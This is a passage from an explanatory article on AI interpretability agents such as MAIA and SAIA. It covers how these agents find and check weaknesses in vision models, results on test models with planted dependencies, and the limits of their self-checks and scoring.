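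They also used one finding to improve a detector. After confirming that it made errors on bicycles partly hidden by a person, they gave such pictures more weight in further training. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary further training on bicycle pictures. This is good evidence that the weakness was real and worth fixing.

Searching existing photographs can't reveal a weakness if the photographs rarely show the situation that triggers it. The hypothesis that detectors miss cars largely hidden by trees, for instance, remained undecided because there were too few examples. MAIA could generate more, but a failure might then come from a fault in the generated trees rather than in the detector. Both approaches can also miss weaknesses that the language model doesn't think of. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues add descriptions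 of the actual images. Their main measure is the share of the ten highest-ranked images that belong to the right subgroup. Hypotheses from the descriptions alone scored only 0.21, compared with 0.62 for hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge and 0.73 for the two together.

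## Checking whether the agent's findings are true

*GH-ESD* could count its true findings because people had defined the detectors' weaknesses beforehand. Most audits have no such answers to compare against, and there were none for MAIA's finding about black Labradors. An auditor can still look for signs of error in the experiment log, or test the agent on models with planted faults and see how often it finds them.

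### Errors that show in the log

Some errors start with a picture that isn't what MAIA requested. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that the 2024 image editor sometimes removed the wrong object and failed at unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase. Stable Diffusion had trouble attaching properties to the right objects, so a request for a black dog on a white sofa might produce a white dog on a black sofa. Anyone who looks at the picture in the log can see that it doesn't match its title, but they can't tell from the activation alone. For example, if the editor leaves the person in place, the activation barely changes, and MAIA may conclude that the neuron doesn't respond to people.

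When MAIA draws a conclusion from one striking image, the log shows a jump in activation and then the final answer, with no tests in between. In one run, MAIA generated an underwater image that activated the neuron more strongly than the exemplars had, then stopped and gave an overly specific description based on that image. The instruction to update hypotheses only after higher activations probably encourages this mistake, because it makes a record activation the most important kind of result. A few more images, such as other underwater scenes and blue scenes on land, would have tested the description with little extra work. Rott Shaham's team also warns about small samples, which appear in the log as a broad claim based on only a few images.

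MAIA phrases edits as replacements and asks a fresh copy of GPT-4V for descriptions, but these built-in remedies mostly address problems with the pictures. Neither makes MAIA run another experiment when it would otherwise stop too early, so the researchers rely on human supervision for that. They also tried freely available models in place of GPT-4V. These did much worse, although early experiments suggested that further training might help.

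MAIA's neuron descriptions scored higher in two of three networks when it used a better image generator. To score the descriptions, the researchers had GPT-4 match each one with prompts for images that should activate the neuron, then recorded the average activation on those images. In the paper's first version, switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3 raised this average from 3.56 to 4.64 in ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 in CLIP, but lowered it slightly in DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88. These averages cover only about 25 neurons per network. In the published version of the test, DALL-E 3 also produced the test images, so some of the gain may come from using the same generator for the experiments and the test.

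### How SAIA tests its own conclusion

Li and colleagues presented SAIA at NeurIPS in 2025, with Rott Shaham as last author. It uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as its backbone model and adds a test that the agent has to pass before it stops. SAIA studies a model's score for one kind of object, as MAIA did in its search for biases.

A round begins like a MAIA run. SAIA looks at the real images with the highest scores, lists hypotheses, tests them on generated and edited images, and states a conclusion. MAIA would stop here, but SAIA passes the conclusion to a separate language model, GPT-4o, which writes 20 image prompts. All 20 images should contain the object, but if the conclusion is right, ten should score high and ten low. The image generator makes the images, the subject model scores them, and SAIA compares the scores with the predictions.

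If the match is poor, SAIA reviews these 20 images together with ten real ones. Its instructions attribute the old conclusion to "a fellow scientist", presumably so that SAIA is less likely to defend it. SAIA has to group the high-scoring images from both sets together and look for what they have in common. It then writes new hypotheses and starts another round. It can do this up to ten times, but most runs end after two to four rounds. If no conclusion passes, SAIA returns the one that best matched the model's behavior. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes.

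The instructions also no longer include MAIA's rule about higher activations. SAIA updates its hypotheses after every experiment, so a surprisingly low score can change them.

Li and colleagues illustrate the process with a model that recognizes suits. SAIA first concluded that the model relied on corporate settings, but in the self-check, some pictures with corporate settings scored low and some without them scored high. SAIA then tried different camera angles, compared male and female wearers, and concluded that the model relied on the wearer being a man. This time, the examples expected to score high got 0.65 to 0.75, and those expected to score low got 0.17 to 0.27. The first conclusion was a reasonable mistake, since many pictures of men in suits are set in offices.

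### Models with planted dependencies

To find out how often such conclusions are right, Li's team built 130 test models that each depend on a known attribute. One is a bird detector that gives a high score only when the bird is on a beach. Each model combines two existing networks. In the bird example, Grounding DINO, an object detector, detects the bird, and SigLIP classifies whether the setting is a beach. For dependencies on a person's age or gender, FairFace, a face-analysis network, replaces SigLIP.

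If O(x) is the detector's score for image x, the test model outputs

- a random number between 0 and 0.1 if the object is missing,
- O(x) if both the object and the attribute are present,
- (1 − α) × O(x) if the object is present without the attribute.

The discount factor α sets the strength of the dependency. A bird that scores 0.89 on a beach gets 0.445 in a forest when α is 0.5, but only 0.089 when α is 0.9. A score of 0.089 is effectively a missed detection, so strong dependencies should be easier to find.

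The paper is inconsistent about what α means. It describes α as the number that multiplies the score, which would make a large α a mild penalty, but it also equates a larger α with a stronger dependency. An appendix labels α = 1.0 as no discount. The formula above comes from the researchers' poster, and it fits the results, because the agents did better at α = 0.9 than at 0.5.

The planted dependencies cover 18 types, including an object's color, material and setting, and the age or gender of the person using it. The team also reversed some of the demographic dependencies, for example with an apron detector that favors men, to see whether SAIA would find a dependency that contradicts common associations. SAIA did worse on these reversed models, although its answers still improved over the rounds. Li and colleagues think the backbone model's assumptions may limit its hypotheses.

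SAIA also had help from its instructions, which suggest looking for effects of setting, race, gender and age. The two sample answers are a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. Many of the planted dependencies are of these types, so the agent had a good idea of where to look, as with the five backgrounds in the dog-breed experiment. The benchmark doesn't include more unusual cues, such as a date stamp in the corner of a photograph.

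### SAIA compared with a MAIA-style agent

Li and colleagues mainly compared SAIA with a MAIA-style agent that has the same tools and backbone model but doesn't check its conclusion. This tests the self-check more fairly than a comparison with the 2024 results would, since GPT-4V and Stable Diffusion v1.5 would have put MAIA at a disadvantage. They also ran ten MAIA-style agents on each model and kept the best answer, and they tried a MILAN-style method that only describes exemplars.

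The researchers scored each description by its predictiveness. As in the self-check, they generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then calculated the share of the 20 that scored as predicted. SAIA's average rose over the rounds, passed those of all three alternatives and approached that of the correct descriptions. SAIA also beat the best of ten separate attempts, so its advantage doesn't come only from having more tries.

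A language model, GPT-4, then compared the descriptions with the planted answer and picked the closer one. At α = 0.9, it picked SAIA's description in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. The preference was weaker at α = 0.5. Even 62% is a modest lead, since chance would give 50%. If SAIA never clearly lost and GPT-4 chose at random when the descriptions were about equally good, a rate of 59% would mean SAIA clearly won in only 18% of cases. The self-check thus seems to improve a minority of answers, at least for models with a single dependency.

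Another ten models had two dependencies each. In five of them, an object got a full score only if it had both attributes. For example, a bench had to be wooden and on a beach. In the other five, either attribute was enough.

| Planted rule | Agent | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both attributes needed (AND) | MAIA-style | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Both attributes needed (AND) | SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
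| Either attribute enough (OR) | MAIA-style | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Either attribute enough (OR) | SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

SAIA therefore succeeded on 80% of the AND models and 20% of the OR models. With only five models of each kind, one different result would change either figure by 20 points. On the AND models, SAIA succeeded four times and the other agent never did, which is reasonable but not strong evidence of a difference (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.048). On the OR models, one success against none is no evidence of a difference, and both agents missed both attributes in three of the five.

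The self-check works better for AND rules than for OR rules. Suppose SAIA concludes that the bench detector relies on wood. Under the AND rule, the ten images that should score high will probably include wooden benches in parks and offices. These will score low, which exposes the missing condition. Under the OR rule, every wooden bench scores high, as predicted, and the conclusion fails only if some of the metal or plastic benches are on a beach. A conclusion that covers only half of the rule can therefore pass. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that SAIA probably stops once it has found one attribute. For the bench detector with the OR rule, its answer was "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings", which is close to both attributes but names neither.

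### Findings in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted dependency, CLIP and YOLOv8. With CLIP, they measured how closely an image matches a phrase such as "a picture of a scientist". SAIA found that CLIP relies on conventional classrooms to recognize teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognize scientists. In driving scenes, SAIA found that YOLOv8, an object detector, gives pedestrians higher scores when they are walking across a city street and are shown from the side.

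The team then checked five findings on real photographs, choosing some with the attributes that SAIA had named and some without.

| Model and object | Generated images, with / without | Real photographs, with / without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
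| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

All five differences go in the predicted direction on real photographs, but they shrink for CLIP and grow for YOLOv8. CLIP's difference for wine glasses nearly disappears. With YOLOv8, pedestrians without the named attributes average only 0.07.

That result could matter for a self-driving car, but the averages don't separate the effects of pose and place. Other differences between the photographs could also account for some of the gap, for example if people away from crossings are usually farther from the camera or partly hidden.

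### Whether the self-check is circular

SAIA's self-check and the predictiveness score are almost the same test. SAIA revises its conclusion until it does well on 20 generated images, and then Li's team scores it on 20 generated images, so we should expect some improvement from this alone. The test is still informative because the result depends on the subject model's scores, which SAIA doesn't control. The best-of-ten method also had the same advantage, since the team chose the best of its ten answers by predictiveness, but it still did worse than SAIA.

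The more descriptions SAIA tests, the more likely it is that a wrong one passes by luck. For example, if passing required at least 15 correct predictions out of 20, a useless description that got each one right half the time would pass about 2% of the time. If SAIA tried ten such descriptions, the chance that at least one passed would be about 19%. Testing the final conclusion on a fresh set of more than 20 images would reduce this risk with little extra work.

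The shared image generator is a harder problem. Li and colleagues found that the generator almost always drew a man when SAIA asked for a person wearing a tie. If a tie detector relies on the wearer being a man, these pictures all score high, and SAIA can't tell from them that gender matters. To study this, the team replaced "person" with "man" or "woman" in the prompts at controlled ratios. SAIA found the dependency at every ratio they tried, but needed more rounds when the generator drew more men than women.

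In another test, they replaced half of the prompts with blank ones, so the generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem and worked around it in 80% of the affected trials, sometimes by editing a real exemplar instead. Unrelated pictures are easy to spot, however, and SAIA might more often miss subtler errors, such as a flag on a flagpole that was supposed to be bare.

The comparison with planted answers avoids part of this circularity, because GPT-4 compares two descriptions with a third, without new images. It also exposes errors that the self-check can miss, such as an answer that gives only one of two attributes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability research, and the OR models are a small example of how it could arise. The survey also cites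 recent calls for interpretability claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong, and planted answers make it easy to prove a claim wrong.

However, success on planted models may not carry over fully to trained networks. Li's team wrote each planted dependency so that a few words could describe it. A trained network may rely on a texture or a mixture of weak cues that has no short description, and an agent that looks for a simple answer may report one that is only roughly right.

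### Agents that examine language models

Researchers have also tried agents on language models, with less encouraging results. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* reports on an agent that explains features of Google's Gemma 2. Each feature is a pattern of activity found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into simpler parts. The team first checked a non-agent method's explanations of 50 features and judged that 38% of them failed. Some were too broad, too narrow, wrong or unreadable. Others described the text that activates the feature when the feature's real role was to influence the model's next words.

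The team then built an agent that could test and refine hypotheses. It could also steer the model, changing its internal activity to see the effect on its output, which should help with features that mainly influence the output. But the agent only matched the scores of Delphi, a library from the research group EleutherAI that explains features without an agent, so access to the model's internals brought no measurable gain.

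Human experts with a full set of tools scored below both, whereas in the MAIA tests on real neurons they did about as well as the agent or better. The experts may have given worse explanations this time, or the scoring method may reward something other than a correct explanation, in which case it could hide a real improvement by the agent. The scores alone can't show which, because nobody knows the correct explanation of these features. Using features with planted answers, like the hidden functions in the 2023 *FIND* benchmark, researchers could test the scoring method as well as the agent.
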